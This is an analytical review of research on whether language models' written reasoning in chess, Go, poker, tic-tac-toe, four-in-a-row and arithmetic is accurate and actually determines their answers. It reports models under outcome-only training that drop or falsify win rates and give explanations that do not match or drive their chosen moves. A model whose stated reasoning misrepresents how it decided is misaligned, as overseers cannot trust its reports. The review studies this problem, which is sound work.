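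*Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026) used a program to check seven models' reasoning for factual errors. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the accuracy of statements about the player's hand, the ways it could improve and the betting odds with a penalty for invented cards. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score, 0.74, but finished fifth in chips, while Claude Opus 4.6 won the most chips. Luck can greatly affect the results of a thousand hands, so the chip totals are only a rough guide to how well the models played.

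## Agreement between the analysis, the score and the chosen move

Even when every piece and move in a trace is real, the analysis may favor one move and the answer name another. Kim and colleagues detect this with their consistency score, the share of positions where the chosen move is the candidate with the highest stated win rate. In an invented example, two traces analyze the same three moves:

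| | Move A | Move B | Move C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine | 80% | 60% | 30% | A |
| Trace 1 | 45% | 65% | 25% | B |
| Trace 2 | 70% | 75% | 30% | A |

Trace 1 is consistent but chooses the wrong move. Trace 2 chooses the best move, A, even though its analysis argues for B. Its win rates are also closer to the engine's, with an average error of 8 points instead of 15. Trace 2 is therefore more useful for choosing a move, but its analysis doesn't explain why A is best.

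### Rewarding each claim

Kim and colleagues propose rewarding the analysis as well as the move during training, a method they call verifiable process supervision. The model first learns the format from the 10,000 synthetic traces, each of which covers the engine's three best moves. A program can then find seven kinds of claim in the model's own traces and give each a reward between 0 and 1.

| Claim | How the program rewards it |
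|---|---|
| Win rate | Full reward within 0.1 percentage points of the engine, none beyond 10 points |
| Advantage in pawns | Full reward within 0.1 pawns, none beyond 3 pawns or for favoring the wrong side |
| Continuation | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for matching the engine's line at depths 1 to 4, up to the first difference |
| Capture | All or nothing, for the right piece and square |
| Check | All or nothing |
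| Forced checkmate | Partial reward for nearly the right number of moves |
| Consistency | All or nothing, for choosing the move with the highest stated win rate |

Between the two limits for a numerical claim, the reward falls in a straight line:

reward = 1 - (d - δ)/(Δ - δ)

Here d is the distance from the engine's figure, δ is the largest error that earns full reward, and Δ is the error at which the reward reaches zero. A win rate that is 5 points off earns 1 - 4.9/9.9, or about half the full reward, and a missing claim earns none.

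The program takes a weighted average of the seven rewards and adds it to the rewards for the format and the move. The weights shift toward whatever the model does worst. If μ is the running average of the reward for one kind of claim, its weight is proportional to

exp((1 - μ)/T)

where T controls how strongly the weights differ. With T = 1, a skill that averages 0.2 gets about 1.8 times the weight of one that averages 0.8. The model soon learned to recognize checks, and Kim and colleagues report that the weight for checks fell from 1/7 to the permitted minimum of 0.05 within 20 training steps. With seven claims and T = 1, the value they list, the formula can't produce a weight below about 0.058, so that run probably used a lower T.

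Adaptive weights helped only modestly in models trained on 10,000 traces. In models trained on a million, they reduced the average win-rate error from 22.0 to 18.7 points compared with fixed weights. The whole method lengthens each training step only slightly, from about 610 to 630 seconds, because the researchers ran the engine on all the positions in advance.

### Better moves and worse win rates

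Kim and colleagues tested two 8-billion-parameter models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had trained to reason. They compared each model after fine-tuning alone, after further training that rewarded only the outcome, and after further training that also rewarded the claims. The positions came from chess puzzles, in which one move is usually much better than the rest.

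After fine-tuning, both models found the engine's best move in about 21% of positions. Outcome-only training raised this to 53.4% for Qwen and 54.1% for Llama, and rewarding the claims gave about the same accuracy. The positions had 27 legal moves on average, so these are large improvements. The traces changed very differently. In the table, a win-rate error of 1 means 100 percentage points.

| Model and training | Win-rate error | Match with engine's continuation | Captures identified | Different moves analyzed | Consistency |
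|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, fine-tuned | 0.310 | 0.323 | 0.399 | 2.2 | 0.961 |
| Qwen, outcome only | 0.452 | 0.183 | 0.215 | 1.6 | 0.721 |
| Qwen, claims rewarded | 0.218 | 0.376 | 0.615 | 3.1 | 0.978 |
| Llama, fine-tuned | 0.346 | 0.341 | 0.463 | 2.6 | 0.978 |
| Llama, outcome only | 0.732 | 0.330 | 0.120 | 2.4 | 0.312 |
| Llama, claims rewarded | 0.286 | 0.362 | 0.523 | 4.9 | 0.985 |

Outcome-only training made both models much better at choosing moves but worse on nearly everything they wrote about those moves. Rewarding the claims avoided this decline and improved every measure in the table over its level after fine-tuning.

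### Missing numbers count as maximum errors

An average error of 0.732 looks impossible for a model that is merely bad at estimating. If it wrote 50% for every move, it would never be wrong by more than 0.5. The explanation is in the scoring rules, which count a missing win rate as an error of 100 percentage points. If a share q of the win rates is missing and the others have an average error of e, the reported error is

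q + (1 - q)e

If the win rates that the Llama model still wrote were as accurate as before (e = 0.346), an overall error of 0.732 means that about 59% of win rates were missing. The same calculation gives about 21% for Qwen. Kim and colleagues confirm that after outcome-only training, models often omitted win rates or gave almost the same rate to every move. The Llama traces still matched the engine's continuations about as well as before, so the model had not stopped analyzing moves altogether.

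The effect was most extreme in two smaller versions of Qwen. After outcome-only training, the 4-billion-parameter version found the best move in 54.6% of positions, with a win-rate error of 1.0 and a consistency of 0. An average error of exactly 1.0 is plausible only if the model had stopped writing win rates. That would also explain the consistency of 0, since there would be no highest rate to compare with the chosen move. The 1.7-billion-parameter version ended with a win-rate error of 0.999 and a consistency of 0.001.

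Kim and colleagues interpret the Llama model's consistency of 0.312 to mean that nearly 70% of its answers contradicted its own win rates. This is probably too strong, because the model analyzed 2.4 different moves on average, and choosing among them at random would have given a consistency of at least 0.42. The lower score suggests that many traces had no usable win rates. Even so, the traces failed to support many of the moves. The model was right in 54.1% of positions and inconsistent in 68.8%, so in at least 23% it played the best move without a higher win rate to support it.

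The paper also gives inconsistent figures for how far Qwen3-8B deteriorated. Its error is above 0.90 by training step 200 in the text, but 0.452 in the table. The table's figure may come from an earlier stage of training, in which case the final model was much worse than the headline figure of 0.452 suggests.

The sample trace pairs an advantage of 3.20 pawns with a win rate of 87.03%. Different measurements do not explain this mismatch, because the appendix derives both figures from the same engine score. Another conversion common in computer chess, 1/(1 + 10^(-cp/400)), gives 86.3%, which is closer to the stated win rate but still different.

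Under the paper's scoring rules, the sample trace could not get full marks, because its win rate and its advantage in pawns conflict. If the true advantage were 3.20 pawns, the stated win rate would be 10.6 points too high and score nothing. If the true win rate were 87.03%, the stated advantage would be almost 2 pawns too low and score about 0.36. The consistency score compares the win rates of different moves, so it would not detect a conflict between the two figures for one move.

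### Why the analysis can drift

Kim and colleagues train with GRPO, which generates several answers to the same position, eight in their experiments, and compares their rewards:

advantage of an answer = (its reward - group average) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Under outcome-only training, two answers in the required format that name the same move get the same reward, even if one contains a careful comparison and the other has no win rates at all, so training reinforces both texts equally. If a change to the model improves its moves but makes its estimates worse, the only restraint is a very small penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model.

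*Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same gap in a task where a model predicts what a program will return. The model can track the program's variables incorrectly, reach the right value by luck, and receive the same reward as if every step had been correct.

The reward affects statements only if they change the outcome it measures. In Kshirsagar's experiment, a false announcement of checkmate was the final answer, so the model lost a point for it, and reinforcement learning eliminated such announcements in the main test. An inaccurate win rate in the middle of a trace does not lower the reward if the model can find the move without it.

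Outcome-only training without the fixed format also produced very different traces. Kim and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with different length limits. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, or pieces of text, it learned to write about 200. With a limit of 2,048, it often went through the legal moves at length, but its overall accuracy was similar. Under the longer limit, answers of 256 to 512 tokens were right 86% of the time, and those above 1,024 only 27%. Harder positions may cause both long traces and mistakes, so length itself may not cause the mistakes.

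Outcome-only training doesn't always cause this drift. When Dionisopoulos and colleagues applied the same outcome-only training to two chess models, the reasoning quality score fell sharply in the model that had learned single best moves but held steady in the one that had learned whole lines. They suggest that the first model was rationalizing a move it had already chosen. It had practiced naming a move immediately, so it probably didn't need the text to choose one. The second model's training lines ended with an estimate of how the engine's evaluation would change, which gave it practice in connecting moves to their consequences. A third model learned best moves first and lines afterward, and its score fell only from 5.1 to 4.8. What a model learns before reinforcement learning may therefore matter as much as the reward.

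### Sound reasoning or a learned format

A consistency of 0.98 is less impressive than it looks, because the fine-tuned models already scored 0.961 and 0.978 when they found the best move only about a fifth of the time. Every synthetic trace ends by naming the best move and repeating its win rate, so a model can learn to give the highest win rate to whichever move it picks, without comparing moves. Rewarding the claims then directly reinforces this pattern. Outcome-only training may have damaged the format more than the reasoning.

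The other measures suggest that format is only part of the explanation. After fine-tuning, Qwen identified 40% of captures. Rewarding the claims raised that share to 62%, and a template can't supply the right piece and square. The lower win-rate error is weaker evidence, since some of the improvement could come from filling in missing numbers.

In one position from the printed traces, the fine-tuned Qwen model with outcome-only training chose a rook check and wrote that it forced checkmate in ten moves with a win rate "over 99.99%". No such checkmate existed, and the model gave nearly the same text for the other candidate moves, with a different first move. The model trained with rewards for its claims compared three rook moves, gave win rates of around 82%, and chose the right one. In other examples, this second model still invented a capture and gave similar evaluations to quite different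 moves.

Kim and colleagues also compared models that chose moves equally well, so that better play couldn't account for better explanations. Three language models rated the traces from 1 to 5.

| Model and training | Best move found | Relevance | Clarity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, outcome only | 50.7% | 2.50 | 2.43 | 2.58 |
| Qwen, claims rewarded | 50.5% | 2.86 | 3.75 | 3.42 |
| Llama, outcome only | 53.9% | 2.06 | 1.99 | 2.27 |
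| Llama, claims rewarded | 53.9% | 2.65 | 3.39 | 3.27 |

This comparison controls for accuracy but not for format. The outcome-only models had never learned the structured traces, and under the instructions for clarity, judges should favor specific evidence such as "centipawn evaluations, and win rates". Under the instructions for relevance and completeness, they should not assess whether such numbers are accurate. A trace full of precise but false win rates could therefore score well. Relevance, which requires reasons specific to the position, improved much less than clarity. The results do show that models can choose good moves without explaining them clearly, since the models whose explanations were rated poorly played just as well.

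The researchers also tried using a language model's ratings as the reward instead of the checks against the engine. Two other judges gave the resulting traces lower scores. The traces often sounded like someone thinking aloud, a style that the model giving the rewards may have wrongly rated as careful reasoning.

### The same test in arithmetic

A test on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, provides better evidence about format. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model, and checked whether each calculation in the working was right and whether the final answer matched the conclusion of the working.

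| Training | Right answers | Right calculations | Answer matches working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 44.6% | 63.8% | 82.1% |
| Then outcome only | 76.0% | 65.8% | 62.1% |
| Then calculations also rewarded | 75.3% | 90.6% | 81.7% |
| Then matching also rewarded | 75.2% | 86.3% | 86.5% |
| Then both also rewarded | 76.3% | 90.5% | 88.9% |

According to the paper's abstract, reasoning can become less accurate and less consistent during outcome-only training. In the first test, only consistency declined, and the calculations became slightly more accurate. In a second test, on a version of the model without prior training in reasoning, correct calculations fell from 66.9% to 61.8%, and answers that matched the reasoning fell from 85.1% to 73.1%. The loss of agreement between the reasoning and the answer is therefore the more general finding, since it occurred in both tests.

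After outcome-only training, 37.9% of the answers didn't match the working, but only 24% were wrong. So for at least 14% of the problems, the answer was right but the working didn't lead to it. Checking only the answers would miss all of these cases.

Rewarding the model only for matching its answer to its working raised the share of correct calculations to 86.3%. The model could have earned this reward without improving its calculations, by copying the answer into the last line of the working. Rewarding only correct calculations also kept matching near 82%, far above its level after outcome-only training. The two properties seem to support each other, which a formatting habit alone would not explain. Arithmetic is an easier case than chess, though, because correct steps usually lead to the answer, whereas correctly identifying a capture rarely settles which move is best.

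### Evidence from other games and tasks

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) also found that outcome-only training makes models' reasons worse. It studied language models that learn from human judgments of other models' answers. Models trained with and without a reward for their reasons earned almost the same reward for choosing the better answer, but without that reward for reasons, the quality of the reasons fell steadily and ended about 24% lower.

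*Prioritizing the Best* (2026) tracked the share of answers that were correct and supported by their reasoning in tasks that combine text and images. This share peaked at 51.2% after 20 to 30 steps of outcome-only training and fell to 47.4% by step 140. Rewarding the reasoning with a learned scoring model helped little, whereas ranking several answers against one another improved accuracy and consistency. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) likewise reports that adding a reward for the reasoning preserved accuracy, without using expert-written traces.

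The evidence from games is more mixed. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) trained chess models on human games, then on synthetic reasoning traces, and finally with reinforcement learning on puzzles. During reinforcement learning, the models became more likely to choose the best candidate move they had considered. This does not necessarily contradict Kim and colleagues, because a model can choose the best of its candidates more often even as the win rates it writes for them become less accurate.

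Training for the game of Go has included a partial reward for stated win rates. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, trained a model called LoGos to analyze several moves, choose one and state its win rate. If the model chose the engine's first choice, its reward was

1 - 0.1 × 10e/(1 + 10e)

where e is the error in the win rate, as a fraction. An error of 10 percentage points costs 0.05, and no error can cost as much as 0.1. Choosing the engine's second or third move costs at least 0.2, so the move matters far more than the estimate. The reward also covers only the chosen move, which leaves the comparison with the alternatives unchecked.

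When *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* asked a further trained version of LoGos about each of two moves separately, the model often put both near 0% or both near 100%. Almost half the win rates in the paper's training data were below 1% or above 99%, so the extreme answers may come from that data and not from Ma and colleagues' reward. Either way, a consistency score means little for such answers, because a difference of a hundredth of a point can decide which move has the highest win rate.

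Poker players rarely write out a win rate for every option, so researchers need another way to test whether the action matches the analysis. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* has a language model rate from 0 to 2 whether the reasoning implies the action taken. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) has a model state its belief about the hidden part of a game, calculates the best action if that belief were true, and compares this with the model's action. This method doesn't require interpreting the prose. The paper applies it to Kuhn poker, a simplified poker game with a three-card deck, and Dark Hex, in which players can't see each other's stones.

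The study also compared the models' actions with the best responses to equilibrium beliefs, which are the beliefs a player would be justified in holding if both players used strategies that neither could gain by changing alone. In Kuhn poker, the actions agreed more with the models' stated beliefs. In Dark Hex, they agreed more with the equilibrium beliefs, but so would random actions. After allowing for chance, the actions fit both sets of beliefs about equally well, so the stated beliefs were no better a guide to what the models did.

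Chance matters even more in an example from *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026), which trained models to play tic-tac-toe with reinforcement learning. Player 2 was to move on this board, where rows and columns are numbered from 0:

```
O | O | X
X | X | .
. | O | X
```

The model wrote that Player 2 should take square (1,2) "to force a win", because Player 1 would then have to block at (1,1). It played that move, which the researchers classified as optimal. But (1,1) already holds an X. The board has four X's and three O's, so it is O's turn, and X wins on the next move whichever of the two free squares O takes. Every legal move was therefore optimal, and the model playing the move it had recommended is not evidence that its plan was sound.

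## Whether the written analysis determines the move

One of the small models in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* had to choose a move for X on this tic-tac-toe board:

```
. | O | X
X | . | X
O | . | O
```

The model took the center, which is the only optimal move because it completes the middle row. Its written reason was that X could win along the diagonal from the top left to the bottom right, but O already holds one end of that diagonal. The model may have misread the diagonal and taken the center because of this mistake, in which case its reason is false but faithful. The text would look the same if the model had instead recognized the middle row internally, or guessed among three free squares, and the sentence about the diagonal had nothing to do with the choice.

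A true analysis raises the same problem, because a model may choose a familiar move first and then write a correct argument for it. If the text contradicts the move, that is some evidence that the text did not produce the move, but agreement is much weaker evidence that it did. The word "faithful" can blur the difference between text that agrees with a move and text that produced it. When Dionisopoulos and colleagues report that a chess model became an unfaithful reasoner during reinforcement learning, they mean that another language model judged its answers to be disconnected from its reasoning, which is a measure of internal consistency.

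Jacovi and Goldberg distinguished faithful explanations from convincing ones in 2020, before the current reasoning models existed. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues showed that a model influenced by a bias in its prompt may write a rationale that doesn't mention the bias. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues altered the reasoning text to see whether the answer changed. An explanation can include reasons that the model did not use, or omit reasons that mattered. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs a model to avoid both failures.

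### Search trees in reasoning traces

In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues examined these questions using four-in-a-row. Players take turns placing a piece on any empty square of a four-by-nine board, and the first to get four in a line wins. The 27 entrants included three models that entered twice, at different reasoning levels. Each pair of entrants played four games, 1,404 in total. The analysis covers the 9,696 traces from the 14 entrants whose full reasoning was available.

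GPT-5 converted each trace into a search tree, a branching record of the moves the player had considered. The first level contains candidates for the player's next move, the second contains the opponent's possible replies, and so on. GPT-5 was told to include only moves explicitly considered in the trace.

To check these trees, a person built trees by hand for 140 traces, ten from each entrant. The researchers compared the two versions by counting the edits needed to turn one tree into the other:

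similarity = 1 - edits / size of the larger tree

The average was 0.956. The two trees were identical for 75% of the traces, and most of the others differed by a single move. GPT-5 found 97% of the moves at the first level and 84% at the fourth, so the deeper parts of the trees are somewhat less reliable.

The trees are mostly shallow. In the hand-built versions, 800 of the 1,150 moves were candidates for the next move, 186 were replies and 164 lay further ahead, so at least 77% of the candidates had no reply. The entrants' average maximum depth ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 half-moves, whereas earlier research estimated that people look 4 to 6 half-moves ahead in this game. The comparison is rough because that estimate came from fitting a model to people's moves rather than from a record of their thinking.

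Entrants that considered more candidate moves won more often. Looking further ahead did not predict a higher win rate after adjusting for the number of candidates. Fourteen entrants are too few to rule out a benefit from depth, but the result raised the question of whether the models used their deeper analysis at all.

### Two ways to choose from the same tree

Chen and colleagues compared rules for turning a tree into a move. Each rule uses a function h(s) that scores a position from the model's side. It rewards central pieces and unblocked patterns, such as three in a row with space for a fourth, and subtracts the opponent's. The full-tree rule is minimax, which also underlies Stockfish's search. It gives each position a value V(s):

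- V(s) = h(s) if the line ends at s
- V(s) = the highest V among the next positions if the model is to move
- V(s) = the lowest V among the next positions if the opponent is to move

The myopic rule scores the position right after each candidate move and ignores everything later:

V(s) = h(s)

The two rules can disagree about the same tree. In this invented example, the model has considered two moves and two replies to each.

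| Move | Score right after the move | Scores after the two replies |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | -3 and 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 and 2 |

The myopic rule selects A, which scores 2 to B's 1. Minimax selects B, because if the opponent chooses the worst reply for the model, A is worth -3 and B is worth 0.

The researchers did not assume that a model always plays the move with the highest value. They converted the values into probabilities:

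P(move) = e^V(move) / sum of e^V over all candidates

The myopic rule gives A a probability of 73%, and minimax gives it 5%. If the language model plays A, the myopic rule predicted the move much better. Repeating this calculation over thousands of turns, with the weights in h fitted separately for each rule and entrant, shows which rule better describes the entrant's play.

One entrant had too few usable trees. For the other 13, the myopic rule fit better and predicted more moves correctly. On 1,236 turns only the myopic rule was right, and on 512 only the full-tree rule was. The researchers also tried a mixture of the two rules, in which a number γ between 0 and 1 sets the weight of the later positions. In the example, A is worth 2 - 5γ and B is worth 1 - γ, so B is worth more once γ exceeds 0.25. The fitted γ was close to zero for every entrant.

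In studies of people playing the same game, tree search predicted their moves better than a myopic rule did. For language models, the myopic rule still fit every model better than the full tree when the scoring function used a more general set of patterns, although γ rose to between 0.21 and 0.44 for three of them.

The models may have accounted for their opponents' threats even though the myopic rule fits well. The function h counts the opponent's open lines, so even without look-ahead it can give a low score to a move that leaves three in a row unblocked. The fitted weights suggest that stronger entrants gave such threats more importance. In a game where many threats are visible as patterns, a player can defend well with little explicit look-ahead.

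The incomplete trees may also put the full-tree rule at a disadvantage. Suppose a trace includes the damaging reply to A but no reply to B. Minimax then compares -3 with 1, although B might have an equally damaging reply. If models examine their preferred moves most closely, minimax will tend to lower the scores of those moves. The researchers showed with simulated choices that their method could usually tell the two rules apart, but a language model might use its look-ahead in some third way. They suggest that models may respond to prominent threats instead of calculating minimax values.

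The comparison also omits turns on which the model played a move that was not in its tree, because the rules can select only moves in the tree. But such turns would be unusually direct evidence that the written analysis did not determine the move.

### Deleting parts of the analysis

The fit shows which rule resembles the models' choices, but not what caused those choices. Chen and colleagues therefore deleted paragraphs from the traces of three models and had each model choose a move again. Claude Opus 4.7 labeled every paragraph by its purpose, the candidate move it discussed, and how far ahead in the game it went. A person who labeled 150 paragraphs agreed with Claude's labels for every final decision and almost every move.

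In every edit, the researchers removed the paragraphs that announced the final decision so that the model could not copy its old answer. Removing only these paragraphs changed at most 2.1% of the moves. The researchers then also removed the whole branch about the chosen move and put parts of it back. As a control, they did the same with the largest branch about another move. The table shows the share of moves that changed in each of the three models.

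| What remained of the branch | Branch for the chosen move | Largest branch for another move |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| Paragraphs that mention only possible next moves | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
| The same, plus paragraphs that mention only the opponent's replies | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

Deleting the branch for the chosen move had a much larger effect than deleting another branch. The written text therefore influenced many of the moves, which is strong evidence that these traces are not just decoration. Restoring the shallow paragraphs removed most of the effect, and restoring the paragraphs about replies reduced it by at most another 2.1 percentage points. Differences this small may be noise, since two of the control figures rose when the researchers deleted less text.

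The experiment doesn't show that the reasons in the shallow paragraphs produced the choice. Deleting the branch also deleted comparisons that mentioned the chosen move, leaving only the analysis of its alternatives. The model may have switched because the name of its original move was no longer in the text. The shallow paragraphs restored both the name and the reasons. Restoring the name alone, or with an irrelevant reason, would have tested whether the reasons mattered.

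Deleting the entire argument for a move also left many choices unchanged. The three models repeated their original move in 68.0%, 61.2% and 39.8% of cases. On those turns, the board and the remaining text were enough for the model to reach the same move.

### From removable text to unused look-ahead

Chen and colleagues conclude that language models generate deep look-ahead but do not act on it. To get from the deletions to that conclusion, four things have to be true:

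1. The deleted paragraphs contained the look-ahead that could have led to the chosen move.
2. The remaining text did not contain the results of that look-ahead.
3. The model did not repeat the look-ahead internally when it chose again.
4. If the look-ahead had influenced the original choice, deleting it would often have changed the move.

The labels were accurate enough to make the first of these mostly safe for the chosen branch. But a player can also choose a move because look-ahead has ruled out the others, and the branches analyzing those other moves were left in place. Deleting the largest of these branches is a weak test, because removing the analysis of a rejected move gives little reason to choose that move.

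The last row of the table is also limited evidence about deep analysis, because the paragraphs restored there mention only the opponent's replies. Paragraphs that follow a move, a reply and a counter-reply were left out in both of the last two rows. The row above is better evidence, because the models repeated at least 95% of their moves there even though almost all the look-ahead in the chosen branch was missing.

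The remaining text may well have contained the results of the look-ahead. Suppose a model writes that it will play in the second row, that the opponent must block on the left, and that it can then win on the right. It then writes a second paragraph saying only that the move in the second row is very strong. Because this paragraph mentions no later moves, it would count as shallow under the labeling rules and stay in the edited trace. The model could then choose the same move without the deeper paragraph, even though it relied on a verdict reached there. Deleting the deeper paragraph and having the model rewrite everything after it would test this.

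The fitted rules are a partial answer to the objection. If verdicts usually came from the deep lines, choices should follow the scores at the ends of those lines, wherever the verdicts appear in the text. But the full-tree rule predicted the choices less well. This evidence depends on the scoring function and on incomplete trees, so some doubt remains.

The experiment made it difficult for the models to redo the analysis in writing. It ended the reasoning section after the edited text and allowed at most 64 new tokens, enough to state a move but not to work through several lines. The model still had the board in its prompt, though, and could have calculated internally while reading. If it did, the written look-ahead was unnecessary, but the result would not show that the model chose myopically.

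Deletion also can't detect look-ahead that only confirmed an earlier preference. A player may like a move at first sight, check three moves ahead for a refutation, find none and play it. Removing the check wouldn't change the move, but the player would have abandoned the move if the check had found a refutation. To test whether a model responds to its look-ahead, an experimenter could replace the successful line with a losing one and see whether the model switches moves.

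The deletions are therefore good evidence that these three models rarely needed the text of their deeper analysis when they gave their answers. Together with the fitted rules, they also make it fairly likely that deeper analysis had little influence on most moves in this game. On 512 turns, however, only the full-tree rule predicted the move, so this conclusion may not hold for every move.

Ignoring deep analysis may be sensible, because a language model that loses track of the pieces after a few moves of analysis would play worse if it relied on the resulting positions. Chen and colleagues offer this as one possible explanation for why the models ignore their deeper lines. Even if it is correct, it does not make the traces more faithful, because a reader would still take those lines as reasons for the move when the model had given them no weight.

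### Other games and internal states

Part of this pattern also appears in chess. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* studied small models whose traces are sequences of moves instead of sentences. During reinforcement learning, the models considered more alternatives, but their maximum search depth hardly changed, and they still had trouble with continuations longer than five moves. This makes it less likely that shallow search is specific to four-in-a-row, but it doesn't show whether the chess models used the deeper lines they did write to choose their moves.

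*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) found that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model's choice developed along with its written reasoning in a very different game, the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting always earns a player more in that round, but both players do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. The model played 250 games against five kinds of opponent, including one that always cooperated and one that copied the model's previous move.

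The researchers stopped each trace after every sentence, asked the model what kind of opponent it faced and what it would do, and read the probabilities of the possible answers directly. The model's belief about an opponent that always defected reached its final value after a median of 29% of the trace, and its belief about the copying opponent after 88%. Its choice of action settled after a median of 98%. For every kind of opponent, changes in the belief predicted later changes in the action better than changes in the action predicted later changes in the belief.

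The probabilities were not stable from the start, as they should have been if the model had chosen its action before writing and then only justified it. This is good evidence that writing the text was part of how the model decided. The 98% figure probably exaggerates how late the decision came, because a small fluctuation near the end counts as unsettled. In one printed example, the model worked out about halfway through that its opponent always cooperated. Within about five sentences it leaned toward defecting, and it kept leaning that way until the end.

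The researchers also deleted single sentences and measured how the model's predictions for later sentences changed. Some deletions had a strong effect, including that of the first sentence to mention that the opponent kept cooperating. This test gives more direct evidence of influence on the later text than on the final action. The model also did not always need to identify its opponent correctly to choose well. Against an opponent that played at random, it made the correct identification only 26% of the time but gave defecting, the best action, an average probability of 87%.

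*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* also reports an experiment on the internal states of the tic-tac-toe models. It used 100 pairs of boards that differed in the position of one piece and had different best moves. Just before a model answered for one board, the researchers replaced part of its internal state with the state from the other. At layer 25 of 28, this made the model play the other board's best move in 66 cases, compared with 10 without the replacement. A state from an unrelated board made it play that board's move in only 12 cases, and replacements at three earlier layers had no effect.

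The experiment finds the information that determines the move just before the answer, but it doesn't show where that information came from. The model's state at that point could combine information from the board with information from the written analysis.

*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* also prints a trace that misdescribes a board but ends in an optimal move:

```
. | X | .
. | X | .
. | O | .
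```

The model wrote that O had two pieces and that only one square was free, but O has one piece and six squares are free. It is O's turn, and any of the four corners leads to a draw under best play, while the other two squares lose. A random move would be optimal two-thirds of the time, so the model's good move is weak evidence that it understood the board in a way its text didn't show.

### Recovering a move from its explanation

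If an explanation gives the reasons for a particular move, a reader might be able to work out the move from it. Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, tested this on 200 endgame puzzles from Lichess. GPT-4.1 mini chose a move for each puzzle and wrote three explanations of it, one brief, one as a calculation, and one as a lesson. A program removed the names of moves from the explanations. Another run of a language model, called the decoder, then had to name the move from the position and the edited explanation.

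When GPT-4.1 mini was the decoder, it recovered the move that the explanation defended in 38% to 40% of cases, depending on the style, and named the correct solution in 6% to 9%. The explanations therefore led the decoder to the model's own choice much more often than to the best move. We would expect this from a weak player explaining its own mistakes, since GPT-4.1 mini had solved only 7% to 10% of the puzzles.

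The recovery rate of about 40% is hard to interpret because the same model wrote the explanations and then tried to recover the moves from them. When it sees a position again, it may choose the same move without using the explanation. The rate was much lower with two other decoders, at 7% to 8% for Llama 3.3 70B and 6% to 10% for Qwen3-32B.

Parfenova gave these two decoders several kinds of text for 50 of the puzzles. The table shows the share of GPT-4.1 mini's moves that each decoder recovered on its first try, with the three styles combined.

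| What the decoder received | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Position only | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Explanation only, move names removed | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Position and explanation, move names removed | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| Position and explanation, all move clues removed | 7.3% | 2.7% |
| Position and an explanation of another puzzle | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Position and complete explanation | 68.0% | 73.7% |

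Both decoders could find a move when the text named it, but an explanation without the name helped them little more than the position alone. For Llama, the difference between 4.7% and 7.3% is about four moves in 150, too few to distinguish from chance. These controls did not include GPT-4.1 mini, so they can't show how much of its 40% came from the explanations.

The test may also underestimate the information in the text, because the decoders often returned no move that a program could read, and each failure counted as a wrong answer. Given only the position, Llama returned a readable move about half the time. On the other hand, removing the names of moves left other clues. More than half of a sample of edited explanations still contained words about pawn promotion, which can narrow the choice considerably in an endgame.

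Even if readers could always recover the move from a model's explanation, that would not show that the explanation was faithful. Suppose a model plays a king move memorized from a similar position, then writes that the king must step in front of the pawn. If only one king move does this, any competent reader can recover the move from that sentence, even though the sentence had no role in the choice.

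Failure to recover the move from an explanation does not prove that the explanation is unfaithful. In chess, the reason for a move is often the sequence of moves that follows, so removing the names of those moves also removes the reason. A faithful explanation may also be too brief to rule out other moves, or the decoder may be too weak to use it. Still, if a strong decoder gains nothing from a complete explanation with only the answer hidden, the explanation probably omits whatever made the model prefer that move. Parfenova likewise treats recovery as indirect evidence about behavior, not as direct evidence of how the model reached its decision.

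In a further experiment, plausible explanations of the wrong puzzle made a model's move preferences worse. Qwen2.5-32B assigned a probability to every legal move in the same 50 puzzles. In the group with brief explanations, it ranked the correct move among its top three in 42% of puzzles when given only the position, but in 26% when also given a brief explanation of a different puzzle. In the group with calculations, adding calculations for a different puzzle lowered the figure from 40% to 22%. Because another model wrote the text given to Qwen, this result does not show how GPT-4.1 mini chose its own moves.

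Familiar chess terms were also only loosely connected with good play. When GPT-4.1 mini's explanations in rook endings mentioned a typical theme, such as an active rook, its move could be recovered from the explanation 52% of the time, compared with 40% when they mentioned none. But the moves explained with a theme were correct less often, 9% of the time compared with 14%.

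## Ways to check a written evaluation

Chess researchers check models' moves much more often than their explanations. Of the 84 groups of studies that Ciancarini and Pareschi sorted in September 2026, six measured whether explanations were correct or useful, and five measured whether the reasoning was faithful. Of the 28 groups that involved language models, 18 tested legality or board tracking and 16 tested the quality of the moves. Only five tested explanations, four tested faithfulness, and two tested calibration or a related measure of risk or uncertainty. These counts depend on Ciancarini and Pareschi's judgment, and nobody independently repeated the sorting.

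A written evaluation usually mixes several kinds of statement, and each needs its own check.

| Statement | What to check it against | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Where the pieces are, which moves are legal | The board and the rules | Whether the fact matters |
| Who won the games shown, and how | The record | Whether those games were typical |
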